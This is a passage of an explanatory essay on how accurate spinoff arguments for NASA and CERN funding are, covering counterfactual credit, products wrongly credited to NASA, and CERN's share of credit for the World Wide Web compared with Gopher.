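# Spinoff arguments for space exploration and particle physics, and how accurate they are

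## What a spinoff argument claims and what it has to prove

Space exploration and particle physics are expensive, and taxpayers cover almost all of the cost. Defenders of the spending usually start with the science or national prestige. Many add that the work also produces useful by-products, such as new materials, medical scanners, software, and engineers who later take their skills to other employers. A spinoff argument is a case for funding a research programme that rests wholly or partly on such by-products.

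NASA and CERN supply most of the examples. NASA, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration, runs the US civil space programme, which covers crewed flight, space science, aeronautics and the technology they need. It employs about 18,000 civil servants, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), and depends on money that Congress votes each year. Congress approved $24.438 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). For 2027, the White House asked for $18.8 billion, a House committee backed $24.4 billion and Senate appropriators proposed $24.9 billion. Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, an advocacy group, thinks a final bill will very likely have to wait for the Congress that meets in January 2027 (*The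 Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, 2026).

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its machines accelerate subatomic particles almost to the speed of light and collide them so that physicists can study what matter is made of. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a ring 27 kilometres around. Governments fund CERN. It puts the 2026 contributions of its 25 Member States at 1,232 million Swiss francs, with the largest shares coming from Germany (20.4%), the United Kingdom (15.1%) and France (13.0%). Associate members add about 44 million. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's contribution on its national income.

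### Spinoff, spillover, counterfactual

*The NASA You Never Hear About* (Isabelle Taft, The American Scholar, 2019) tells a story that illustrates the basic terms. Jason Holmberg, a software engineer and conservationist, wanted to recognise individual whale sharks from photographs because physical tags succeeded only about one time in a hundred. When his program stalled, a friend at a NASA centre raised the problem with colleagues over beers, and an astronomer suggested the Groth algorithm, which was used to map the stars in Hubble Space Telescope images. The algorithm also worked on whale sharks, whose spots are as distinctive as a fingerprint and look much like a cluster of stars to a computer.

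Holmberg's software is a spinoff, meaning a product, technique or skill that came out of a programme with another purpose and found use outside it. Divers and biologists all over the world now use it without having paid for Hubble or worked on it. Their gain is a spillover, meaning any benefit or harm from research to people who neither paid for it nor carried it out. The definition includes harm because people may dispute whether a by-product is a benefit, as they do with more capable AI, the main by-product of AI safety research. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the programme had not existed. Here one can only guess whether Holmberg would have given up or found another matching method, perhaps a year later, and how much Hubble helped the sharks depends on which.

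### Four steps, any of which can fail

Anyone who argues from a by-product to a budget has to establish four things:

1. The product came from the programme.
2. Without the programme it would not have come, or not so soon.
3. It is worth a stated amount.
4. That amount bears on whether to fund the programme.

Many people credit NASA with Teflon, Tang and Velcro, none of which it invented, even though a technology's origin is a matter of historical record and should be the easy part of a spinoff argument to prove. Sources can also disagree about the details of genuine spinoffs. For example, NASA dates its work on memory foam to the 1970s, while The American Scholar dates it to 1966.

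Even if a technology did originate in a space or physics program, it might have been developed without that program. NASA's Apollo Guidance Computer was one of the first computers to use integrated circuits, but the military was developing the same technology and usually gets more of the credit. Chips would surely have arrived with only one of these two customers, and the dispute is over how much later. Economists call the part of a benefit that would have occurred anyway "deadweight". *Returns and Benefits from Public Space Investments 2021* (2022), a know.space review for the UK Space Agency, judged deadweight to be low for most space investments but could not quantify it, even after examining 52 recent studies. It also could not draw any conclusion about displacement, the private investment that public money drives out, because it found only one weak reference. The spinoff argument therefore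 rests on an impression that deadweight is low.

The value of a spinoff is also hard to state because it can change over time, and even become negative. NASA developed inflatable suits that squeezed astronauts' legs to keep blood flowing to the brain. The military used them on bleeding soldiers in Vietnam, and they became standard equipment in American ambulances. Studies in the 1990s raised concerns that the suits restricted breathing and damaged tissue, and by 2000 emergency doctors had turned against them. A few years later doctors tried a version without inflation, which avoids those dangers, on women bleeding after childbirth. In a study in Egypt and Nigeria it cut blood loss by more than half. Estimates of the invention's value made in 1985, in 2000 and today would therefore all differ.

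Few researchers have tried to quantify the benefits of spinoffs. In the studies it reviewed, know.space counted 125 quantified benefits to commercial users, a category that includes what firms gain from satellite services as well as new products. It counted only two quantified benefits from active technology transfer, the category closest to the classic spinoff, and 33 described only in words. Much of the measured return on space spending therefore comes from the intended use of satellites.

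### A formula for counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit is the part of a by-product's value that would have been missing, or would have come later, without the programme. In its simplest form it is a product of three numbers:

C = V × T × s

V is the product's yearly value once people have adopted it, measured as what users gain over their next best alternative, minus the cost of making the product. Sales are a poor measure of V because a customer who would otherwise have bought something nearly as good gains only the difference.

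T is the number of years by which the programme brought the product forward. If someone else would have developed it T years later and it would then have caught on at the same pace, the programme added exactly T years of full benefit, however slow the uptake and however long the product stays in use. If nobody else would ever have made it, T is its whole useful life. Nobody can observe T directly, so historians estimate it from signs such as rival groups working on the same problem, independent inventions and patents filed elsewhere.

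The last factor, s, is the programme's share of the total contribution. Few spinoffs leave a space centre ready for sale, so companies adapt them, test them and pay for the factory. *Spinoff 2026* (2026), NASA's official collection of such stories, states in its small print that the users who supplied the information acknowledge NASA technology as having contributed "wholly or in part". Daniel Lockney, who runs NASA's technology transfer, asked Taft, if NASA improves a device and someone else sells it successfully, "how much credit can we take for it?"

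If a product needed both NASA and a firm, it would not exist if either were missing, so each can truthfully claim its full value. The two claims then add up to twice the actual value. Multiplying by the share s prevents this double counting, but the split is somewhat arbitrary. A government deciding on one programme alone, and confident that the firm would still do its part, could reasonably leave out s and subtract the firm's costs instead.

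Some invented figures show how much rides on T. Let a heat-resistant coating be worth $10 million a year, let a rival have been four years behind, and let the space programme have done half the work. The credit is 10 × 4 × 0.5, or $20 million. With the rival one year behind it falls to $5 million. With no rival at all, and a useful life of 17 years (the median duration of benefits in the know.space review), it rises to $85 million. Someone who ignores both the rival and the firm will claim $170 million. (A fuller calculation would also discount later years, which matters little when T is small.)

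### From a credit to a budget

Even a correct figure may be little help in deciding whether to fund the programme. Twenty million dollars is less than a tenth of one percent of NASA's 2026 budget. *Spinoff* told nearly 2,000 stories in its first 43 yearly issues, or about 46 a year. If there were no other by-products, NASA would need credit for an average of more than $500 million from each to repay one year of spending at today's level. The comparison is crude, because *Spinoff*, with three writers and editors, surely misses cases, and a few items, such as the image sensors in phone cameras, may be worth far more than all the rest. But it does show the scale of benefit that by-products would need to justify a space budget on their own.

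Spinoffs rarely have to justify the whole cost of a programme. A defender who thinks the science is worth nine-tenths of the cost needs spinoffs to justify only the remaining tenth. But medical and energy research have spinoffs too, so those from space count in its favour only to the extent that they exceed what the same money would yield elsewhere. Past spinoffs are also an uncertain guide to what further spending will produce. Apollo sped up some technologies in the 1960s, when NASA took about four percent of federal spending, but that may not recur in a programme that NASA's administrator, in *Statement of Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), describes as flying repurposed Space Shuttle hardware. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who supported space exploration, also objected that one can develop a household appliance for much less than the price of a Moon landing.

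### How by-products travel

By-products reach the outside world by four routes, and the claims made for them tend to break at different points.

Some spinoffs begin when a firm or hospital adopts hardware or techniques that a programme's engineers built for their own use. This often happens through technology transfer, in which a laboratory deliberately passes its techniques to outside users. Jackie Quinn, an engineer at Kennedy Space Center, developed a form of iron that cleans up contamination left by early launches. It became NASA's most-licensed technology and has since treated sites in Australia and France. Licence records make a technology's origin easy to prove, but it is harder to prove how much of the credit for its benefits belongs to the programme.

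Knowledge that a laboratory releases freely, as CERN did with the World Wide Web, leaves no such trail and has no price, so its value has to be estimated indirectly.

Spinoffs can also come from contracts, because a firm that builds magnets or rocket parts to an unusual specification may learn something that it later uses for other customers. Governments closely watch how much of this business their firms win, and CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* tracks each Member State's "industrial return", which compares that business with what the state pays in. The business itself is not a spinoff, since any public purchase pays its suppliers, but what the firm learns from the work is a by-product.

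Finally, spinoffs include the people a program trains. Some 400,000 people worked to put a man on the Moon, and many moved to other sectors when Apollo ended. It is hard to tell how much of their later work resulted from Apollo, because people able enough to build a Moon rocket would have learned something useful elsewhere.

### How far NASA and CERN rely on the argument

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, requires the agency to share information about its activities and their results as widely as is practicable and appropriate. NASA could have met this requirement by publishing everything, even if it had never contributed to a consumer product.

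The push for products came after Apollo, largely from NASA's supporters in Congress. NASA had run a Technology Transfer Program since 1964, but members of the House Committee on Science and Technology complained that its leaders did too little to show voters what the technology did on Earth. Representative Bob Casey later recalled telling them to get into problems "such as waste treatment". In 1976 NASA began publishing *Spinoff*, and the 56 items in the first edition included a sewage plant. Its supporters in the House put favourable press articles into the Congressional Record. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, told Taft that the agency still produced *Spinoff* "really for the Hill", meaning for Congress. Its writers have never calculated a total from their stories. Lockney's doubts about credit are one reason. Taft gives another in The American Scholar, which is that critics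 would demand a higher return once NASA published one.

NASA's *Spinoff* is in its fiftieth year. In the release for the 2026 edition, NASA quoted its administrator, Jared Isaacman, on "returns well beyond the mission itself". When Isaacman asked Senate appropriators for money in April, he did not mention spinoffs. He led with a crewed Moon landing by 2028, followed by a Moon base, a commercial economy in orbit and on the Moon, and new science missions. He closed with inspiration, including the children who dress as astronauts for Halloween. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* argues for a lunar outpost that would "establish U.S. dominance on the Moon". Senate Republicans, in the Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, speak of winning a race against China. The year before, NASA's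 *President Trump's FY26 Budget Revitalizes Human Space Exploration* also put human exploration of the Moon and Mars first.

The White House's 2027 budget request is consistent with the speeches. It would raise exploration funding by 9.4% and cut the directorate that houses both *Spinoff* and the Technology Transfer Program by 32%, according to the House Science Committee. These figures don't show what would happen to technology transfer, which is a small part of the directorate, but an administration that funded space exploration for its by-products would be unlikely to start its cuts there.

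In Article II of the CERN Convention, CERN's founders limited the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", required it to publish its results or make them generally available, and listed advanced training for researchers among its tasks. They named no industrial application. CERN now describes its mission more broadly. *General Overview of CERN KT activities* (Anelli, 2025), by the head of its Knowledge Transfer group, lists technology and innovation as one of the mission's four pillars, alongside research, education and collaboration. CERN says the group's 2025 highlights include applications in healthcare, aerospace and quantum technology, and help for its partners' competitiveness.

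The documents CERN uses to decide what to build still put physics first. In May 2026 its Council adopted the *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026), in which an expert group recommends a new electron–positron collider for detailed study of the Higgs boson, the particle discovered at the LHC in 2012. The group's mandate was to advance fundamental physics and keep Europe in a leading role. Its summary of the case for the collider lists "significant societal benefits" last. The group does call knowledge and technology transfer "a pillar of basic research", and in its advice on public communication it wants outreach to highlight the "societal and economic benefits of future colliders". CERN will need a receptive audience, because the Council has told its managers to seek extra contributions from governments before it decides on the collider, which it hopes to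 do by 2028.

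## How products come to be wrongly credited to NASA

Members of Congress who defend NASA's budget sometimes credit the agency with products that it only bought. On 17 December 2005 the House of Representatives debated the first bill in five years to authorise NASA's spending. According to the Congressional Record (2005), Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said the space programme had developed cell phones, cordless appliances, Velcro and Teflon, and that none of the technologies she named "would be possible without NASA research". Ralph Hall, also of Texas, added magnetic resonance imaging and microchips, neither of which NASA invented.

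Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, responded to Johnson's speech within minutes. In *Space Urban Myths*, Cowing (2005) pointed out that a DuPont chemist had discovered Teflon in 1938, twenty years before Congress created NASA. He did not mention Velcro, which Johnson had wrongly credited to NASA in the same sentence as Teflon.

### Products that NASA bought

The chemist Roy Plunkett discovered Teflon by accident while looking for new refrigerants. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used it during the Second World War, and DuPont registered the name in 1944, according to Invention & Technology's *Nasa Spinoffs* (2008). NASA later used Teflon in heat shields, spacesuits and cargo hold liners.

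General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957, and supermarkets stocked it from 1959. NASA put it on the menu in 1962, when the astronaut John Glenn tested eating in orbit.

George de Mestral, a Swiss engineer, invented Velcro. He had the idea in 1941, after a walk on which burrs stuck to his clothes or his dog (accounts differ), and he copied their tiny hooks in fabric. Apollo astronauts used Velcro to keep their equipment from floating away.

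The "space pen" differs slightly because its inventor did have astronauts in mind. Paul Fisher designed a pen that writes without gravity, using a sealed, pressurised cartridge to push thick ink to the ball. He paid for the work himself. NASA tested the pen for about two years and then bought some for $2.95 each, according to the Museum of Flight's *Debunking NASA Space Spin-off Myths*. It first flew on Apollo 7 in 1968.

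### Better versions of things that already existed

Other claims are harder to judge because NASA did some of the engineering. NASA's 2007 web page *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions* discusses several of them.

NASA is sometimes credited with inventing products that it only improved. The first quartz clock dates from 1927. In the late 1960s NASA and a private company made a more accurate one, which was sold for a few years. NASA also built a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity for Skylab, its 1970s space station. Honeywell sold a version to households, which could lower the sensitivity to avoid false alarms from cooking, but it was off the market by 2007. Inventors had patented the bar code by 1952, and NASA later developed bar code labels that could survive harsh conditions on space shuttle parts.

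Cordless tools are the best-known example. Black & Decker showed the first cordless tool in 1961. In the mid-1960s Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, hired Black & Decker to design tools for NASA. One was a wrench for the Gemini flights that could turn a bolt in weightlessness without turning the astronaut.

NASA developed *a* smoke detector, and people who hear this can easily repeat it as the false claim that NASA developed *the* smoke detector.

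### How the mistake spreads

The error usually starts when NASA visibly uses a product that already exists. Millions of people knew about the Moon landings, but few had any reason to know that Teflon came from a refrigerant experiment at DuPont. The products also suited space so well that they seemed likely to have been invented for it. An article in The Conversation on Apollo's by-products calls the Teflon myth reasonable because Teflon resists heat and spacecraft need materials that do.

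Advertising then strengthened the link. Tang had not sold especially well before Glenn's flight, but afterwards it appeared in space-themed commercials throughout the 1960s and 1970s, and sales rose sharply. General Foods benefited as long as customers associated Tang with astronauts, so it did not have to claim that NASA had invented the drink, and it had no reason to correct customers who assumed it had.

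NASA had little reason to discourage them either. Ed Buckbee, a former public affairs officer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said in a 2007 Sun Journal article that in the 1960s NASA sometimes got credit for things it had only used, and that science writers and fact sheets weren't always accurate. The agency wanted to keep Apollo funded, and it made little effort to separate fact from fiction. Cowing, in the same article, thought the incentive had not changed. "NASA has no need to correct people who are speaking good about it," he said, when so many others wanted to speak ill of it.

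By the time a claim reaches a speech in Congress, it has been familiar for decades, and someone giving a two-minute speech is unlikely to check it. Johnson's mistakes probably made no difference to the bill, which had strong support from both parties. But she claimed that the technologies would have been impossible without NASA, and some of the products she cited existed before the agency did.

NASA has since tried to correct the record. Its 2007 page states that Tang, Teflon and Velcro are not spinoffs, and by January 2009 NASA had given the corrections a page of their own. But NASA's own staff still sometimes credit the agency wrongly. In the NASA podcast episode *There's More Space in Your Life Than You Think* (July 2026), the host tells listeners that they might have "NASA inventions" at home. His examples include cordless power tools, which NASA had disclaimed in 2007, and GPS, which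 the US military developed. Later in the episode, Daniel Lockney, the head of technology transfer, says he takes no credit for Tang, Teflon or Velcro.

Even people correcting the myths make mistakes. The Sun Journal article dates Teflon to 1941. Invention & Technology says Tang flew only once, on Glenn's flight, while the Museum of Flight says it flew on Apollo missions and is still aboard the International Space Station. These errors don't affect the main point, but they suggest that few people check this history against original records.

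### By-products that did start at NASA

NASA has a much better claim to memory foam, which researchers developed under a NASA contract to make aircraft seats more comfortable and safer in a crash. Invention & Technology credits engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1968, though other sources give different dates. The foam softens with body heat, absorbs impact and slowly returns to its shape. Manufacturers later used it in football helmets, medical cushions and mattresses. It came from NASA's aeronautics work, so defenders of crewed spaceflight cannot simply count it as a benefit of that program.

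The image sensor in phone cameras came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that builds planetary probes. Eric Fossum's team there wanted a light, low-power spacecraft camera that took sharp pictures. They put the camera on a single chip using CMOS, the standard process for making computer chips. Lockney, who was not at NASA then, says the agency did not know what to do with it beyond spy cameras and novelties. Phone makers saw a use for it, and several paid NASA royalties. He jokes that NASA is therefore responsible for social media, but that would credit the agency with the work of everyone who built the phones, the networks and the websites.

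The clearest case of a NASA contract leading to a consumer product is the Dustbuster, Black & Decker's cordless vacuum cleaner. NASA wanted Apollo astronauts to bring back samples from below the Moon's surface, often far from their lander, so they needed a drill with its own power supply that would work without air and at extreme temperatures. Black & Decker already had cordless tools, but this drill had to run on a small battery, so the company's engineers developed a computer program to design a motor that used as little power as possible. Black & Decker and NASA tested the tools under water and in diving aircraft, which briefly produce weightlessness. The Apollo 15 crew used the drill on the Moon in 1971.

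Black & Decker then used the program, and what its engineers had learned, to design battery-powered appliances. The Dustbuster went on sale in 1979, eight years after Apollo 15. NASA had contributed a difficult specification, money and help with testing, while Black & Decker had contributed its earlier cordless tools, its engineers and the idea of a small vacuum cleaner, which it then made and sold.

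A company that already made cordless tools would probably have tried a cordless vacuum cleaner eventually, so how much credit NASA deserves for the Dustbuster depends on how many years the Moon drill saved. NASA, *Invention & Technology* and Bandari (2019), in *Giant Leaps in Innovation*, all trace the Dustbuster to the drill, but none estimates the time saved.

NASA may also sometimes get too little credit. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, Ed Saltzman, a NASA aerodynamicist who cycled to work in the California desert, noticed how much air the square-fronted trucks stirred up as they passed him. He and his colleagues fitted rounded panels to a box truck, found that it used less fuel, and took the idea to the manufacturers. As Lockney tells it, the manufacturers turned it down, brought out similar trucks the following year and patented the design as their own. The manufacturers said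 they were already working on it, and the trucks would look the same either way. If they were, NASA may have brought the change forward by only a few months, but if Lockney is right, it deserves a good deal of credit for fuel savings on nearly every long-distance truck since.

### How a product gets into *Spinoff*

NASA defines a spinoff as a commercial product that uses its technology or "know how" and benefits the public. If the technology helps people but nobody sells it, as when NASA's methods helped restore artworks damaged in a fire, NASA calls it a "success" instead. To appear in *Spinoff*, a product had to meet at least one of the seven criteria in NASA's *Be in Spinoff* (2008). The product might have been:

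- designed for NASA, to its specifications, and then commercialised;
- made with a part or process involving NASA technology, including a change to an existing product;
- designed with significant help from NASA laboratory staff, which could mean testing in NASA's facilities;
- the work of a former NASA employee who had learned the relevant skills there;
- sold under a NASA patent licence or waiver;
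- developed with help from NASA's technology transfer programmes;
- developed under either of two government research programmes for small businesses.

Many of these criteria cover help with development, so a product can meet them even if NASA did not invent it. Speedo tested fabrics for its LZR Racer swimsuit in a NASA wind tunnel. Peter Toma already had software that translated Russian into English, and he added English to Russian when NASA needed both directions for the joint American and Soviet flight of 1975. The chemist Carl Marvel first made the fire-resistant material polybenzimidazole in the 1950s. NASA's need for fireproof clothing after a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew did much to bring it into use, and firefighters now wear it.

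Helping to improve an existing product can be worth more than inventing a new one. In 1971 American fire chiefs complained that their crews' breathing gear weighed about 30 kilograms, and some firefighters abandoned it to reach the fire. NASA used its experience with spacesuits to help make a lighter set that people would wear, though it did not invent breathing gear.

Companies could nominate themselves. On its form, NASA asked them to describe the product briefly and then to "describe the NASA connection". NASA staff chose the stories, and the criteria do not mention outside reviewers. One criterion, that NASA technology was "integral to the product's existence or commercialization", comes close to a counterfactual test. But a product could qualify without meeting it, and the form had no question about what the company would have done without NASA.

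The stories also include products that are not really by-products. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a ventilator with fewer than 100 parts, none of which other ventilator makers needed. They finished a prototype in 37 days, and NASA licensed the design free to 36 companies. Lockney reasonably counts this among NASA's successes. But the engineers set out to make a ventilator, so it is an example of capable people being paid to solve a problem directly, and only weak evidence about the side effects of exploring space.

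NASA's *About Spinoff* counts more than 2,000 products and services that "began as, or have benefited from, NASA technology". This is good evidence that NASA's work has reached many industries and that many companies are willing to acknowledge it publicly, although free publicity gives them a reason to. The total does not show how many of the products NASA invented, because "benefited from" can mean a product was tested in a wind tunnel for a few days. It also does not show how many are still on sale, what they are worth, or which would have existed without NASA.

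The total is also approximate. NASA's *Spinoff 2017* (2017) put it at more than 2,000, and the agency has added dozens of stories a year since. Like claims about the products, the number can change as people repeat it. Bandari, writing for the American Institute of Physics on the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, attributes to NASA the claim that it produces nearly 2,000 new spinoffs *each year*. At that rate, *Spinoff* would have covered only about one in forty of them.

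### Putting a dollar figure on the stories

The first issue of *Spinoff*, in 1976, opened with a foreword by Edward Gray, a NASA official, who wrote that technology transfer had "more than paid for" the cost of space exploration. NASA later funded a study that allows a rough check on such claims.

The Chapman Research Group's 1989 study, *An Exploration of Benefits From NASA "Spinoff"*, started with cases that had appeared in *Spinoff* between 1978 and 1986. The researchers contacted more than 400 companies and found 259 cases in which they could quantify benefits that NASA's technology had contributed to. The study's announcement, which survives as UNITEX Network's *Study Identifies Economic Benefits From NASA Technology Spinoffs* (1989), gives totals of $21.3 billion in sales and more than $315 million in cost savings, and estimates of more than 350,000 jobs and $356 million in federal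 corporate income tax.

The figures came from discussions with the companies. That was probably the only practical method, since only the companies knew how much each product had sold. But they had little reason to play down the link to NASA, and the total includes all sales that NASA's technology "resulted in or contributed to". If a company made a small change to a successful product with NASA's help, all of that product's sales could count.

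John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, examined the total in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (1995). He reports that Chapman's researchers attributed only about $5 billion of it to products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology, including $1.6 billion for medical instruments. The researchers conceded that NASA's contribution to the remaining $16 billion could be a relatively small percentage. More than $10 billion of that remainder was sales of commercial aircraft.

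Even the $5 billion is uncertain. A company can say with some authority that it would not have made a product without NASA, but it usually cannot know whether a competitor would have made something similar a year or two later. The figure also measures sales, which overstate the gain. The tax estimate is only 1.7% of sales, which gives a rough idea of the size of the overstatement.

Pike compared the $5 billion with the more than $54 billion that NASA received from 1978 to 1986 and concluded that spinoffs returned about ten cents on the dollar. He judged NASA's aeronautics research much better value, because $2.5 billion of spending had produced $10 billion of aircraft sales. But this credited NASA with all the sales of aircraft to which it had contributed an unknown share, which he had criticised others for doing.

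Pike's ten-cent figure is also unreliable. Lockney says a NASA idea usually takes 10 to 15 years to become a commonplace product, so many of the products in the study probably came from research that NASA had paid for before 1978. The 259 cases were also a small part of the 20,000 to 30,000 applications of NASA technology cited in the announcement. Counting the rest would raise his figure, but replacing sales with actual gains would lower it, possibly by more. NASA was already paying for a second study to estimate the full impact.

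## The World Wide Web and how much credit CERN deserves

Tim Berners-Lee, a British software engineer, invented the World Wide Web while working at CERN, so unlike Teflon and Tang, it did originate where people say it did. The Web is a system of linked pages that runs over the internet, the older network that connects the world's computers. Horst Wenninger, who took part in CERN's discussions about the Web in the 1990s, claims in *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about* (2013) that by 1999 the Web was creating more wealth than any government investment in basic research had cost, but he gives no calculation. He may well be right about the total, but CERN's share of the credit could be much smaller, since something similar might have been invented without it.

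### From a proposal to a public release

Berners-Lee wanted to solve a record-keeping problem. In *Information Management* (1989), he told CERN's managers that people typically stayed for two years and took much of what they knew with them. Anyone who changed part of an experiment had to find out which other parts, programs and people the change would affect. Often somebody had recorded the answer, but on one of several incompatible kinds of computer, where nobody else could find it.

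Folders did not help much, because a document about two subjects had to go in one place. Keywords failed because two people rarely chose the same ones. Berners-Lee proposed hypertext, text with links to other documents. Staff would be able to link anything to anything, from any type of computer, without asking a central office. Programs called gateways would make existing databases look like linked pages, so the system would be useful before anyone had written much for it.

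Mike Sendall, Berners-Lee's group leader, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the proposal, which CERN keeps in its archives. The Web never became an official CERN project, according to the Web Foundation, but in September 1990 Sendall gave Berners-Lee time to work on it. He also agreed to buy a NeXT desktop computer. Berners-Lee recalled for CERN's seventieth anniversary that there were committees for new experiments but none for global hypertext systems, so he fitted the work around his other tasks.

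By the end of 1990 Berners-Lee had a working server, the program that sends out pages, and a browser, the program that displays them. Robert Cailliau, a Belgian engineer, had joined him, and a student, Nicola Pellow, was writing a simpler browser that would run on any machine. The first popular use was the CERN phone book, which physicists had until then read by logging into a mainframe. Berners-Lee announced the software on internet discussion groups in August 1991, and in December a particle physics laboratory in California set up the first server in the United States.

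The Web still had only 26 reasonably reliable servers in November 1992, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, a chronology Cailliau compiled. Berners-Lee's team was too small to write good browsers for every type of computer, so he asked volunteers on the internet to help. The most important browser was Mosaic, which Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. It showed pictures inside the text, and by September 1993 it ran on ordinary PCs and Macintoshes.

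On 30 April 1993, two CERN directors signed a statement putting the basic browser, the server and a library of shared code into the public domain. Anyone could use, copy, change or distribute them without paying. Berners-Lee (1993) told users in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* that the statement set no precedent for other CERN software.

A company can change public domain code and sell the result as its own. In November 1994 CERN therefore kept the copyright on its next version and gave everyone a free, permanent right to use and modify it. As CERN's *Licensing the Web* explains, this secured credit for the laboratory, but the licence still let others release modified versions on their own terms.

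### What CERN supplied and what it borrowed

CERN gave Berners-Lee a problem to solve, a salary, a computer and a manager willing to let him experiment. It also gave him a network connection, though later than it could have. Ben Segal, who coordinated CERN's use of the internet's protocols, the common rules by which computers exchange data, recounts in *Internet prehistory at CERN* that the laboratory restricted them to its own site until 1989. CERN opened its first outside connections after a changeover that January, and Berners-Lee wrote his proposal almost immediately afterwards. Segal believes the Web could have come considerably earlier if CERN had connected sooner.

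Most of the Web's components came from outside CERN. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a US network that began by linking a handful of university computers. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described a desk-sized machine for following links between documents on microfilm. Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext", and Doug Engelbart built a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Berners-Lee, quoted in City AM's *On this day*, said that "most of the technology involved in the web" had "all been designed already".

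Berners-Lee's own contribution was to combine hypertext and computer networks in a way that existing products did not. When he surveyed the hypertext systems of 1989, most kept all their pages in a single database, and few allowed links from one database to another. A US government workshop on hypertext standards had concentrated on formats for exchanging material, and publishers wanted to put such material on optical disks. Berners-Lee wanted links between computers that shared only a network.

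CERN's most distinctive contribution may have been giving the Web away. In a passage of *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* that Willison (2025) quotes, Berners-Lee says he persuaded his managers to do this because he was already asking people to fill the Web with material and could not also ask them to pay for each search or upload. In the same essay, he finds it hard to imagine a big technology company agreeing to this for no commercial reward.

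### Why the Web left CERN

Berners-Lee and Cailliau wanted CERN to lead the Web's development, which they estimated would take about 35 new posts for software developers. Management turned them down. CERN's Member States were pressing it to cut staff costs and free up money for the Large Hadron Collider, and their delegates argued that specialised institutes could take over the Web, according to Wenninger.

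He looked for support elsewhere in Europe and found little. National telephone monopolies dominated the continent's networks and showed no interest in a broader vision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered Berners-Lee a post as director. Berners-Lee asked whether CERN could match the offer. Wenninger knew it could not and encouraged him to accept.

Berners-Lee moved to MIT in 1994 and founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops common standards so that no company can lock the Web into its own system. According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, the laboratory withdrew because further development went beyond its primary mission. In December 1994 the CERN Council approved the Large Hadron Collider on a tight budget. INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, took CERN's place as the consortium's European host.

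CERN gave up the Web, its most valuable product, because of the Large Hadron Collider, and most of the Web's growth happened elsewhere. This makes the Web an awkward example for a spinoff argument.

### Gopher and the other rivals

The strongest evidence that something like the Web would have appeared without CERN is that a similar system, Gopher, came first. In early 1991 the University of Minnesota wanted a system for sharing campus information. A committee of more than 20 people had met for months without producing any code, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016). Farhad Anklesaria and Mark McCahill, who worked in the university's support centre for personal computers, came up with a simple design, and their small team wrote Gopher in about three weeks.

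Gopher presented the internet as menus. Users chose an item and got a document, a search box or another menu, which might be stored on a computer in another country. The committee hated it and the university banned further work, but one of the programmers released it anyway in April 1991, four months before Berners-Lee announced the Web's software to the public. Within a year there were hundreds of Gopher servers.

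The two teams met in March 1992 at a conference in San Diego, where Berners-Lee proposed combining their systems. McCahill looked at the Web, which then had no graphics, and declined.

In February 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge businesses hundreds to thousands of dollars for its Gopher server software. Educational users were exempt. Many users had contributed code for free and felt betrayed. Some worried that the university would also charge for versions that other people had written from scratch, according to Wikipedia's *Gopher (protocol)*. CERN gave up its rights to its Web software less than three months later.

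Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, says the fee "socially killed" it. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* reports that Berners-Lee also gives the fee a lot of weight. John Levine, who wrote a popular guide to the internet in 1993, disagrees. His *How Gopher Nearly Won the Internet* (2016) argues that the Web would have won even without the fee, because it was general enough to absorb Gopher's links and everybody else's search tools and software archives.

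This cannot be settled from the dates, because the first test version of Mosaic appeared in the same month as the fee. Users did not leave Gopher at once. Its traffic grew by 997% in 1993, and it had nearly 7,000 servers in April 1994, while the Web had about 1,500 registered servers that June. Web traffic overtook Gopher's around then, although Lee points out that the traffic figures overstate the Web's use, since one illustrated page can require many separate files. The fee probably hurt Gopher mostly by discouraging developers who might have improved it.

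Lee asks what would have happened if all the work that went into the Web had gone into Gopher instead. Gopher could have grown beyond its plain menus, since many of Mosaic's features soon appeared in Gopher programs too. There were other candidates, including Hyper-G, an Austrian system that Gopher's creators thought was better than either Gopher or the Web. Brian Carpenter, who followed the growth of these systems from CERN, thinks another graphical browser would soon have appeared without Mosaic (Carpenter 2016, in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*), though he is talking only about the browser. According to ITPro's *Photos*, Berners-Lee has conceded that many others could have come up with a similar system.

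The timing of his proposal supports the same conclusion. The idea of hypertext was more than forty years old, but Berners-Lee made his proposal within about two months of CERN's connection to the outside internet. If the Web had been held up by the lack of a network rather than by the difficulty of inventing it, other people were about to get the network too.

### Would a rival have been open?

A rival to the Web could have appeared soon and still been worse for its users. Commercial online services such as CompuServe and America Online already sold news, shopping and messaging to subscribers, each on a system it controlled. In France, millions of people used Minitel, a network of home terminals that the state telephone company had set up. These services made money by charging for access, so their operators had little reason to build a system on which anyone could publish for free and without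 permission.

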